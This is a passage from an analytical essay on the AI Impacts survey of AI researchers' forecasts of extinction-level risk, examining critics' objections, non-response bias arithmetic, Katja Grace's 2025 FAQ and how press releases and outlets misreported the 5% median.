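Later in January 2024, Scientific American put the critics' objections to Grace in an article about the survey. Thomas Dietterich had declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the survey included questions about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems.

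Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers regard existential risk as a concern, and that there should be "at least one survey" about it. This answers van Erven's point about priorities but not Dietterich's about the wording. She could have answered Dietterich better with her own data. The extinction-or-disempowerment questions, which don't ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, drew higher average answers than the question that does, so the assumption is unlikely to have raised the numbers. Dietterich could still say that merely asking about extinction makes it seem more likely, which the survey doesn't test.

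Van Erven, too, thought the early January headlines had overlooked a result. In the same survey, 1,345 people rated their concern about eleven AI scenarios over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, and 86% called it a substantial or extreme concern, according to AI Impacts.

The article also reported that AI Impacts had received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced the questions. Grace said that this criticism was "probably hard to head off", and pointed out that she had written at length against the case for expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. The funding is a reason to look closely at the questions, but it isn't proof that they are biased.

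Scientific American correctly reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and it kept the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Its headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, made a stronger claim than the subheading, which said only that the survey "may have been biased". The article includes no measurement of exaggeration. Grace gave her interview before publication, so she could not respond to the headline in it, and the article carries no correction.

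In the same article, Margaret Mitchell said she suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations and that the respondents are therefore more junior, which the survey team could check. On 30 January 2024 Harlan Stewart, one of the survey's authors, added a question and answer about seniority to the 2023 results page, according to the AI Impacts wiki's edit record. AI Impacts did not connect the edit with the article, and may have planned it anyway.

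Mitchell was right about who replies, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But their answers were much the same, with 59.0% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of all participants. AI Impacts concluded that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures but slightly understates the differences by experience. The share giving at least a 5% chance was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with at least ten, and 48.0% among those with at least twenty, whose median estimate was just below 5%.

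Grace could explain more on podcasts than in a magazine. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future*, she and the host discussed the methods of the 2023 round and what the results might mean for policymakers and the public. The extra time is useful because the exact wording of the questions matters, but people who choose such an episode are probably not the ones who skimmed a headline.

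### "Half of AI researchers"

There is no known public correction of this claim by the survey's authors, whether addressed to Tegmark, the Center for Humane Technology or anyone else. The 2022 results page lists ten notable citations, including a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Harari and others. AI Impacts gives only the title and outlet of each, so the essay's inclusion is neither an endorsement nor a criticism. Tegmark's essay and the Center's talk are not on the list.

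The survey's authors may have stayed silent because they thought the wording close enough, because they wrote to somebody privately, or for some other reason. AI Impacts thanks Tegmark for help with the 2023 survey, so they had some contact with him, but outsiders don't know whether the essay came up. A person correcting the claim can't say that the survey's authors have rejected it, but can quote Grace's "48% of respondents" from August 2022 and put the 17% response rate beside it.

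One forum writer did change the wording after ordinary readers objected in the comments. The post had said "48% of researchers", and the readers objected that this was 48% of the people who had replied. The writer had thought this obvious but agreed that a reminder was a good idea, and changed the text to begin "In a survey".

### Choosing a channel

The forum writer's edit is the best argument for contacting the outlet directly, because only the outlet can change the text that people are still reading and linking to. A request is most likely to succeed when the mistake is a plain factual error, such as "58% said 5%". The request should quote the sentence, give the survey's figure and offer a replacement of about the same length. Grace and her colleagues may have sent such requests, but no public example from these years shows how editors responded.

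Survey authors should still get their own page right first, because every other correction will link to it. The page has room for the exact survey question and can be changed at any time. But it reaches only people who check, who are a small part of any newspaper's audience. A dated list of changes and a citation that leads to the current version would help those readers.

Social media is quicker, since a thread can go up within hours of a misleading headline. Other people can then use it in arguments the author never sees, as happened with Grace's thread on non-response. But short posts risk leaving out context, and the Birdwatch note shows how easily one true number can then be used to rebut another true number.

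An interview can reach the audience that saw the error, but the journalist chooses the subject. Scientific American's interviewer asked whether the survey should have included a question about extinction at all, and the printed answers are about that. An author who also wants a misreported figure corrected has to bring it up and have a one-sentence correction ready.

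## The 2025 FAQ and the dispute over who answered

The misreadings so far have been about what researchers answered, but in 2023 a dispute began over how many of them had answered. The people who got the number wrong were trying to correct the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from losing control of AI. They looked up the 2022 data and found 162 answers behind the claim.

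Sundin (2023) wrote in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, published on the news site Warp News on 9 May, that the question had "a response rate of four percent". The next day Michael Wooldridge, a computer science professor at Oxford, called the article "worth reading". The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the same objection that year. The critics had counted correctly. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers, of whom 162 answered the loss-of-control variant and 149 the general variant, under 4% in each case.

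### Where the 4% comes from

The 4% is the product of two numbers. Of the 4,271 people contacted, 738 answered at least one question, a response rate of 17.3%. Of those 738, 162 answered the loss-of-control variant, which is 22.0%. Multiplied together:

0.173 × 0.220 = 0.038, the same as 162 ÷ 4,271.

Only the first number measures how willing people were to take part. The second is low mainly because AI Impacts showed that variant to only some of the respondents. Sundin treated both as measures of refusal and wrote that even 22% was "still low". The 2023 round does no better by this method, at 3.6% (661 answers from 18,459 people), although 95% of that year's respondents answered one of the three variants. Splitting the question into twenty variants could push the figure below 1% even if no one else declined.

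What 162 answers can tell anyone depends on their number, and hardly at all on what fraction of the field they make up. Pollsters routinely describe millions of voters from a sample of a thousand. If the 162 are a random draw from the respondents, the usual 95% margin of error on a share near half is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) = 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points either way. According to Sundin, 81 of the 162 gave 10% or more, exactly half, so the share among everyone who took part was probably between 42% and 58%. That is imprecise, but it rules out the idea that only a fringe of the respondents was worried. The 661 answers in 2023 gave 51%, with a margin of about 4 points.

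This margin of error covers only random variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for any differences between the people who replied and the 83% who didn't, which is a separate and bigger problem.

Sundin was right on some other points. A *New York Times* essay by Yuval Harari and others had cited "over 700 top academics", and Sundin pointed out that roughly that many people took the survey, but far fewer answered the question. He also complained that campaigners had picked the variant with the 10% median and left out the broader one with a 5% median. His claim that Max Tegmark's sentence in TIME came from the same 162 answers is weaker. Tegmark didn't mention control, and his "half" fits the 48% from the "extremely bad" question just as well.

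### Grace's reply, and the year it describes

Grace published her FAQ on 31 October 2025, almost two and a half years after Sundin's article. Without naming any critics, she writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods, and accepts that the 2022 write-up, which she calls "terse", may be partly to blame. It probably was, because AI Impacts had reported 738 responses, "some partial", and had said that "a subset" of participants received the extinction questions, without giving its size. A critic who counted the answers in the dataset got 162, but could not tell from the write-up how many people had seen the question.

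The FAQ has a dozen questions. Some of Grace's answers correct factual errors, while others defend the survey against criticisms that counting can't settle, a difference that matters when quoting her.

| Question, shortened | Grace's answer | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did many respondents skip questions? | No | Correction |
| Did only a handful answer the extinction questions? | No | Correction |
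| Did many people drop out? | No | Correction, for 2023 |
| Was the work too poor for a journal? | No, a journal published the 2016 and 2023 rounds | Correction |
| Is the survey small? | No | Correction for 2023, defence for 2022 |
| Is the method good overall? | Stronger than is typical | Defence |
| Was the response rate low? | No | Defence |
| Did worried people inflate the risk answers? | Probably not | Defence |
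| Does the survey please its funders? | Unlikely | Defence |
| Is it wrong to guess without good models? | No, because policy already rests on guesses | Defence |
| Does "5%" mean something much smaller? | Unlikely to be a big issue | Defence |
| What are the most serious weaknesses? | Three limits | Concession |

To correct the 162-answers claim, she first points out that questions were randomly assigned, and then that few people skipped the questions they saw. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and conditional questions. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, was answered by 90%. Of everyone who started the survey, 95% reached the demographic questions at the end. The "extremely bad" question was answered by 97%, and one of the three extinction-or-disempowerment variants by 95%.

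All of these percentages come from the 2023 round. The critics were writing about 2022, five months before the 2023 survey opened. Grace does say at the top that she is discussing 2023 throughout and that the other rounds are "very similar". On this point they weren't, as the counts in Grace and colleagues show:

| | 2022 | Share of 2022 respondents | 2023 | Share of 2023 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
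| Answered at least one question | 738 | 100% | 2,778 | 100% |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 73% | 2,650 | 95% |
| Answered the "extremely bad" question | 559 | 76% | 2,704 | 97% |
| Answered any extinction-or-disempowerment variant | 311 | 42% | 2,637 | 95% |
| Answered the loss-of-control variant | 162 | 22% | 661 | 24% |

The 73% figure appears in the journal version of the paper, which came out the same month as the FAQ, but not in the January 2024 preprint. Grace doesn't mention it in the FAQ.

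The 2022 count was low because about 200 respondents left before the end and AI Impacts didn't assign either variant to some of those who stayed. Grace and colleagues write that over 90% of those who saw a question answered it. If that holds for 2022, at most about 345 of the 738 respondents saw either variant, and nearly 400 saw neither. Of those who saw neither, only the respondents who left early are a possible source of bias.

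The random assignment of questions also had a small flaw. People who had taken the 2016 survey, or a similar one in 2019, got the same questions as before instead of a new random set. AI Impacts doesn't explain how it assigned these people the extinction questions, which were new in 2022.

Grace tests whether dropouts could have changed the 2023 median by working through a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of people left before the end and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. The "extremely bad" figures can be used to check this kind of reasoning. On that measure, 57.8% of people answered 5% or more, so every answer above roughly the 42nd percentile is at least 5%.

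The same calculation gives a much wider range for 2022. About 268 of the 559 people who answered the "extremely bad" question put the probability at 10% or more, and another 179 respondents did not answer. The share among all 738 is 36% if none of those 179 would have said 10% or more, and 61% if all of them would have. The range for 2023 is 37% to 39%.

The 2023 round is therefore the best evidence that dropouts did not distort the 2022 answers by much. In the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the mean for the general variant was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and for the loss-of-control variant it was 20.5% and then 19.4%. If many sceptics had dropped out of the 2022 survey, the 2023 means should have been clearly lower, because hardly anyone dropped out that year. On the "extremely bad" question, the share giving 10% or more did fall, from 48% to 38%. But missing answers alone could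 explain that only if just 11 or so of the 179 people who gave no answer (6%) would have given 10% or more, compared with 48% of those who answered. Some real change of opinion, or a change in who replied, is more likely.

Someone correcting the 4% claim should therefore leave out the FAQ's 95% and 96%, which are correct but for a different year. An accurate correction is "The survey had a 17% response rate. Of its 738 respondents, 162 got that version of the question, and another 149 answered a similar one." This corrects the critics' arithmetic but keeps the valid part of their objection, that only a minority responded.

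### How wrong could a 15% response rate be?

Survey researchers distinguish item non-response, when someone skips a question, from unit non-response, when someone never takes the survey. In the 2023 survey, item non-response was tiny, but unit non-response was 85%.

Grace answers "No" to the question of whether the response rate was low. She cites Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. Surveys sent to more people had lower rates, and Hamilton expected about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000. The preprint also cites a survey of life scientists that had a 15.7% response rate, and the FAQ mentions that O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in 2025. So 15% is ordinary for a survey of this kind. A typical response rate doesn't rule out bias, though, because low response rates can bias the other surveys too.

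A more useful exercise is to work out how far the missing people could move the result. In 2023 about 58% of the respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Write *s* for the share of the non-respondents who would have done the same. Then the share among everyone contacted is

0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85 × *s*.

If *s* is zero, this comes to about 9%. If *s* is one, it comes to about 94%. The response rate and the answers alone allow anything in between:

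| Share of non-respondents who would have given 5% or more | Share of everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 49% | 50% |
| 58% (the same as respondents) | 58% |
| 100% | 94% |

Neither extreme is believable. The lowest figure requires that none of the more than 15,000 non-respondents would have given a 5% chance, although most respondents did. Opinion would have to determine perfectly who replies, but people also ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Margaret Mitchell told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Reminders and payment can also turn non-respondents into respondents. In 2022, the first invitations got an 8–9% response rate and repeated reminders raised it to about 17%, so around half of the eventual respondents had not replied at first. In the 2023 pilot, substantially more people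 responded when offered $50 than when offered nothing.

The table also shows that the survey's best-known number, the 5% median, could fall if non-respondents were somewhat less worried than respondents. The median stays at 5% or more only if at least 49% of non-respondents would have given an answer that high, nine points below the 58% of respondents who did.

Even the bottom of the range shows that some people who work in AI fear for human survival, contrary to the old assumption that none do. About 1,560 published AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, and that number holds whatever the others believe.

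### What the evidence says about the people who stayed away

The 2023 invitation emails, as vague as the earlier ones, gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients probably didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction. They did, however, see the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds. Grace thinks the links revealed little, because the abstract of the 2016 paper is about timelines and the 2022 results page takes a while to reach extinction. That is true of the page, which first mentions extinction in the summary, after the methods. But by October 2023 a recipient could easily have heard of the survey from the *New York Times*. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this more openly in the paper than Grace does in the FAQ, calling such familiarity "increasingly likely" because so many people had read about the survey or taken it. Thomas Dietterich,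 who declined to take part, evidently recognized the survey, as he told Scientific American that the questions had the same slant "as in previous years".

In 2023 another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened it. Grace calls the possible bias small, since they could see only three pages of questions before having to answer one, and only the third mentions extinction. It could still matter in the worst case, where these 492 people and the 74 respondents who skipped the "extremely bad" question would all have answered below 5%. The share answering 5% or more would then fall from 57.8% to 47.8%, and the median would drop below 5%. But if just 13% of the 566 would have answered 5% or more, the median would not drop below 5%. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them would have answered below 5%, so the people who left probably biased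 the result little.

Grace also treats the low dropout rate as evidence about people who never started the survey. She reasons that if people disliked questions about AI risk enough to refuse the survey, more of those who were surprised by the questions would have quit. This argument has some merit, but someone halfway through a 16-minute survey that pays $50 has more reason to continue than someone reading the invitation has to start. The same reasoning would also count against the 2022 round, when over a quarter of those who started did not finish.

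Some recipients might have recognised the organisations behind the survey, which have links to the AI safety community, the people working to prevent AI catastrophes. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with no logo and with different combinations of logos from Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. All the logo combinations had response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Some affiliations did better than others, but in no pattern she could make sense of. Oxford alone did especially well, for example, while Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the university, did especially badly.

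Grace says the trials were not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and sent tiny batches. With a batch of 200 (an invented size), a response rate of 8.5% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a logo could have raised replies by a third without the trial detecting it. Response rates also don't show whether a logo changed who replied. A safety organisation's logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, leaving the response rate the same but making the answers more alarming. To rule that out, Grace would have to compare the answers people gave under each logo, and she reports only response rates.

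Her better evidence on recognition comes from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts was then, in her words, "extremely non-famous", yet the response rate was a little higher than in 2023, and the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was the same 5%.

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and some have written to check that their colleagues had been invited. She estimates how many did take part from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine".

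This argument is strong, and Grace could have taken it further. Even if all of the 10.3% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance and were all removed, the share at 5% or more among the rest would be 47.5 out of 89.7, or 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. Removing them all is far harsher than any reasonable adjustment, because some of these people belong in the sample and some must be sceptics.

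She also looks at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey to make a point about it, so this is good evidence that the 5% median wasn't due to people who were already very worried about AI.

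This check has two weaknesses. First, it compares medians. On the "extremely bad" question, a fifth of all respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, so two groups can differ a good deal and still share a median of 5%. Comparing means, or the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, would be a better test. Second, the check addresses worried people who were keen to reply, but not confident sceptics who refused. Those sceptics would have thought about the subject a lot, so they would not show up in a group of people who hadn't.

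Grace knows of a few people who refused on principle. In 2024 she added a link that let people explain why they were declining, and only twelve out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences of such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". From this she guesses that objectors might be around 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely, and she expects the effect to be small.

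The calculation supports her, but only narrowly. If 10% of the non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest were like the respondents, the share at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%. If 16% were objectors, it would fall to 50%. Two out of twelve is 17%, but a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 2% to 48%, so the poll can't support either side.

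The team looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in 2023. Women were about two thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. (In the FAQ, Grace follows the preprint in comparing women's participation with the "base rate". The journal version compares respondents with non-respondents.) Only about one researcher in ten was a woman, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the results much. Even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to answer 5% or more, a large, hypothetical gap, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall share giving that answer by about half a percentage point.

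Grace writes that the other group, people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia, were 84% as likely as average to take part (the paper describes them only as "people in Asia"). Their median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions was 10%, against 5% for graduates of North American and European universities, so more responses from them would have had the opposite effect, making the results slightly more worrying.

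The biggest gap in participation that the team found was for people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Industry and academia had the same median of 5%, so the gap seems harmless if the industry researchers who replied think like those who didn't, but comparing public CVs can't test that assumption.

The demographic gaps give a sense of how much response rates might vary with opinion. If opinion affected response rates by at most the factor of 1.5 that Paul Christiano used in the forum exchange, 48% to 67% of everyone contacted would have given at least 5%, and 29% to 48% would have given at least 10%. Opinion could matter more than demographics, since the survey was about opinions, but none of the checks suggests that it mattered several times more.

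These ranges are much narrower than 9% to 94%. The median researcher probably gives at least 5%, but the margin is small.

### Funding

The FAQ discusses the suspicion that funders had shaped the questions, which Grace had encountered earlier in Scientific American. The preprint names one funder, Open Philanthropy, and the journal version adds a second, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of it also goes to the respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 reducing bias and then put it back. This is a convincing reply to the charge of tampering, though her answer leaves out better evidence. The team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, and most questions have kept the same wording since 2016. It has also published the full set of questions and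 the anonymised data, so anyone who suspects the team of bending the results can rerun them.

But Weiss-Blatt's concern in Scientific American was who sets the agenda. Funders who worry about extinction can draw more attention to it by paying for surveys that ask about it, without anyone altering an answer. Grace does not address this in the FAQ. The objection is to which surveys exist, so more surveys on other subjects would answer it better than any defence of this one.

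### Whether "5%" means 5%

Critics have also asked whether respondents meant what they typed. People who rarely use probabilities might write 5% for something they think is barely possible. The best reason to suspect this is the lightning experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023). People who saw examples of rare events and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of the risk nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

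Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that if 5% meant a tiny number, the people who wrote 10% or 50% would have to be confused too. She knows of only one experiment that has found such an effect, and says that even if it were common, nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate.

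The second of these is the strongest, and another result supports it. In 2022, a quarter of the respondents to the "extremely bad" question entered exactly 0%, so people who wanted to dismiss the risk knew how to. The first is weaker because respondents like round numbers, and some may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, their actual estimate is perhaps 1% or 2%, though hardly one in 20 million.

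Her last argument is that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, when they should give lower ones if the effect were real. On the extinction-or-disempowerment questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little. But people who worry about AI also think about it more, and Grace and colleagues themselves say it is unclear which causes which.

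One of the paper's tables on this point also looks wrong. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%. But the next table gives a median of 5% for people who had "thought more". If the tables describe the same people, they can't both be right. The FAQ's main claim, about people who had thought little, doesn't depend on the 71% figure, but that figure isn't safe to quote until the team explains it.

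According to Grace and colleagues' summary, Karger and colleagues also asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The AI experts' median was within a factor of two of the ESPAI's 5%, even though their question was narrower, which suggests that AI specialists do believe the risk is about that large. The superforecasters' lower figure is a reason to doubt that the specialists are right.

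A different kind of doubt came up on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer of the post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* found researchers' public behaviour "wildly out of step" with the claim that half of them see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a commenter questioned whether the survey answers could be read that way at all. Respondents may honestly type a number into a form in a few seconds without it being a belief they act on. The FAQ doesn't address this doubt, and a survey can't easily resolve it.

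### What Grace concedes

Grace lists three limits at the end of the FAQ. Experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, as shown by the gap between their dates for all tasks and for all jobs. Non-response bias is hard to eliminate. It is also "not entirely clear" what kind of extremely bad outcome the respondents have in mind.

The last is the most important for anyone quoting the survey, because it affects the word headlines use most, "extinction". Grace has little evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Besides the write-in answers, she has only her experience that AI researchers often say they are more concerned about other issues. The 2023 ranking of eleven AI scenarios fits this impression, as a powerful AI system with the wrong goals was not among the five that drew the most concern. But the ranking can't show how the 5% divides between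 extinction and other outcomes, because somebody can worry more about deepfakes than about extinction and still put 5% on extinction.

The survey's other numbers can't separate extinction from disempowerment either. Grace and colleagues point out that the medians for the "extremely bad" question and the extinction-or-disempowerment questions are close, and suggest from this that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or severe disempowerment. This may separate those two from lesser disasters, but a researcher who gives 4% to permanent rule by machines and 1% to everyone dying will answer 5% to both questions, and so will one who has the proportions reversed. To tell them apart, AI Impacts would have to ask about extinction alone.

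Grace writes that the three limits "don't affect our results about expert concern about risk of extinction or similar". That is true as long as "or similar" is included. A critic who says the survey never measured the chance of extinction alone is correct, and the FAQ is the best source to quote for this.

To address non-response, she suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. This could help a great deal if combined with the smaller random sample a commenter proposed on the forum. If the team drew 1,000 names at random and half of them replied, with 58% again at 5% or more, the worst-case range would shrink from 9–94% to 29–79%. The answers of people who took part only for the larger sum would also hint at how those who never take part would answer. Money may not be enough, though, since the $100 offer in 2022 did not raise the response rate.

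The team could also check for non-response bias without a new survey. It sent at least four reminders in 2023, so it could compare the people who answered the first email with those who answered only the last. If the late group was clearly less worried, the non-respondents probably were too. If the answers hardly changed from one reminder to the next, that would support the 5% median better than anything in the FAQ does. The paper's appendix on participation bias does not include this comparison.

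## Wording the press release and the summary

Several outlets published stories on 4 January 2024, the day AI Impacts announced the 2023 results. The preprint is long, so reporters probably relied on the survey team's shorter texts. That month AI Impacts put out a press release, posted the results on social media and summarised them on its blog, and the preprint had an abstract. The journal version, published in October 2025, has a new abstract. These five texts describe the same answers about extinction, and their wording already partly suggests some of the later misreadings.

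### One result in five texts

In the press release's headline, the median expert gives a "5% chance of human extinction". On social media the team wrote "Median 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction or similar". AI Impacts used nearly the same wording on its blog and explained that the wording covered four questions, one about the overall value of the future and three about extinction. Both abstracts leave out the median and give a range for the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more.

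| Text | Median | "At least" | Disempowerment | Range across question variants | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release (headline) | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Social media post | Kept | "5% or more" | "or similar" | "About a third to a half", across four questions | Dropped |
| Blog post | Kept | "5% or more" | "or similar" | "a third to a half", with a description of the four questions | Dropped |
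| Preprint abstract | Dropped | "at least a 10% chance" | "as bad as human extinction" | 37.8% to 51.4%, with no reason for the range | Dropped |
| Journal abstract | Dropped | "at least a 10% chance" | "as bad as human extinction" | 38% to 51%, "Depending on how we asked" | Dropped |

The 5% in the release's headline is correct, since the median was exactly 5% on three of the four questions. The headline doesn't need "at least" because the median respondent did say 5%. The phrase is essential only when reporting how many researchers gave that answer or a higher one, and it was missing from the outlets' reports that 58% of researchers gave "a 5% chance".

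The bigger problem with AI Impacts' headline is that it gives a median for extinction alone. No question in the survey asked about extinction alone, so no such median exists. "Expert" is also a little generous, because readers who see "median expert" next to a probability will assume expertise in forecasting, which Grace and colleagues don't claim for their respondents.

The social media post is much more careful but has a different error. It gives the share of people who answered "over 10%", where the blog post correctly has "10% or more". This makes respondents look slightly more worried than they were.

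DailyAI, a news site, embedded the social media post in its story, including the phrases "5% or more" and "or similar". But its own text reported that almost 58% of the researchers "believe there's a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly dire outcomes". The writer kept the second outcome but dropped "or more", even though the correct version appeared a few paragraphs below. The same article reproduced the preprint abstract's sentence about 10% correctly and almost word for word. It seems that reporters are more likely to copy a result correctly when a complete sentence gives the number and its qualifier together.

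The 58% figure doesn't appear in either abstract, the post or the blog summary. Reporters must have found it in the body of the paper or in each other's stories. DailyAI and the Washington Examiner ran the same quotation from Grace, which the Examiner credits to *New Scientist*. So it isn't fair to blame AI Impacts for the most common error of that week.

The release is more relevant to IT Brew's article, which gave an "average estimate of 5%" for AI "causing human extinction". That wording has the same omission as the release's headline and changes "median" to "average". The reporter interviewed Grace and could have taken the phrase from the paper, so the resemblance doesn't prove that it came from the release. But a reporter who checked the sentence against the headline would have found no mistake.

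Lack of space is a poor reason to leave out details of a survey result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the study of a Harvard audience, gives in a single sentence the whole survey question, the median and mean answers, and the number of people who answered.

### What changed between the preprint and the journal

The two ends of a range such as "between 37.8% and 51.4%" are results for different questions. On the "extremely bad" question, 37.8% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 51.4% did on the loss-of-control variant. Readers could mistake the range for a margin of error around one true share.

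Readers took the range as a single quantity. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, refers to "a non-negligible proportion (37.8% to 51.4%)" of researchers without mentioning question wording. It came out in the same month as the journal version, so it presumably relied on the preprint. Grace and colleagues fixed this in the journal abstract by adding "Depending on how we asked". They also rounded the figures to 38% and 51%, which makes them look less like precise measurements.

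Other changes remove smaller traps:

- The preprint abstract has "of these net optimists 48% gave at least a 5% chance". In the journal this became "48% of these net optimists", so the group now comes straight after the number. The Independent had reported the 48% as a share of all the researchers.
- In the same sentence "superhuman AI" became "high-level machine intelligence", the term in the survey question. The example "such as human extinction" disappeared, and what is left is "extremely bad outcomes".
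- AI systems "achieving" milestones by 2028 became milestones "being feasible", which is what the survey asked about.
- "In the largest survey of its kind" gave way to the month of the survey, October 2023. A date is more useful to somebody quoting the paper years later.
- The 2022 round now has its sample size beside it, 738, so readers can see that the 13-year shift in the date for human-level AI starts from a much smaller survey.

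These edits line up well with the misquotations, though a journal's reviewers could have asked for any of them.

The new abstract is weakest on participation. Grace and colleagues added that they took "significant steps" to limit bias and that "most groups responded at similar rates". Most groups did, but readers can't tell from this sentence that people in industry, women and highly cited authors were all clearly less likely to take part. Writing "Of those invited, 15% took part" would have taken less space, and it would have answered the complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum that readers of the preprint had to wait until about page 20 to learn the response rate.

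Both abstracts also leave out the median of 5%, the survey's most quoted number. The figure "5%" appears there only in the sentence about the optimists, who are a subgroup of the respondents.

### Russian roulette

In the press release, AI Impacts also compared the mean answer to the general variant with the odds in Russian roulette. The arithmetic is right, since the mean was 16.2% and one bullet in six chambers is a 16.7% chance.

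There is a decent argument for using the mean. If someone adopted the estimate of one of the 1,321 respondents chosen at random, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 16.2%. The median doesn't reflect how high the most worried respondents' estimates are, which arguably matters when the question is about the end of humanity. The team itself averages all respondents' forecasts to get its dates for human-level AI.

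But the comparison suggests that researchers typically see one-in-six odds, and they don't. Only 47% of them answered 10% or higher, so more than half were well below the odds of the game. Since the median was 5%, the less worried half contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 2.5) ÷ 0.5 = 27.4%.

So the 16% comes from averaging two quite different groups, and few people in either would have picked it.

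The one-in-six figure behind the Russian roulette comparison is one of four means. The others were 9%, 14% and 19%, or roughly one in eleven, one in seven and one in five. The lowest came from the "extremely bad" question. The odds in Russian roulette are also known, because the number of chambers fixes them, whereas the survey figure is an average of guesses. The comparison also makes death the only bad outcome, but the question included futures with survivors.

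The comparison is understandable, because a bare 5% is hard to interpret. IT Brew's reporter wondered in print whether it was good or bad, and Grace answered that it was "totally bad news". But the 5% is a median, and a comparison based on the mean doesn't help anyone interpret it. Readers who see 5% in the headline and one in six further down may think the survey asked two different questions. "One in twenty" would have been duller, but it would have matched the headline.

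Something very similar happened with a British study of fetal alcohol spectrum disorders. Its estimates of the share of children who screened positive ran from 6% to 17%, depending on how the researchers handled missing data. *Risk messages relating to fertility and pregnancy*, an analysis of how such findings reach the public, follows the numbers from the study to the press release to 16 media reports. The press office quoted the 17% accurately and 13 of the reports repeated it, but eight put it in their headlines as "one in six", presenting the top of the range as the finding. The roulette line doesn't seem to have spread as widely, as DailyAI, IT Brew and the Washington Examiner all left it out.

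### The "prevailing view"

The release also contains the phrase "prevailing view", which fits poorly with the preprint it announced. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues describe "a lack of apparent consensus among AI experts on the future of AI".

It is defensible to say that most respondents thought the danger wasn't negligible, since 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The same claim about the whole profession would be true only if nearly half of the people who didn't reply agreed, which is likely but unproven. There was no majority view on any particular probability, as answers ranged from 0% to well above 25%. The term "majority view" best fits a different result, which is that about 70% of respondents wanted research on minimising AI's risks to have a higher priority.

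Grace put it better when she told *New Scientist* that "most AI researchers don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", and that this general belief was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk". The first remark would be better with "in our survey" added. The second is a good argument against using an exact percentage as the headline.

### What press releases do to the news

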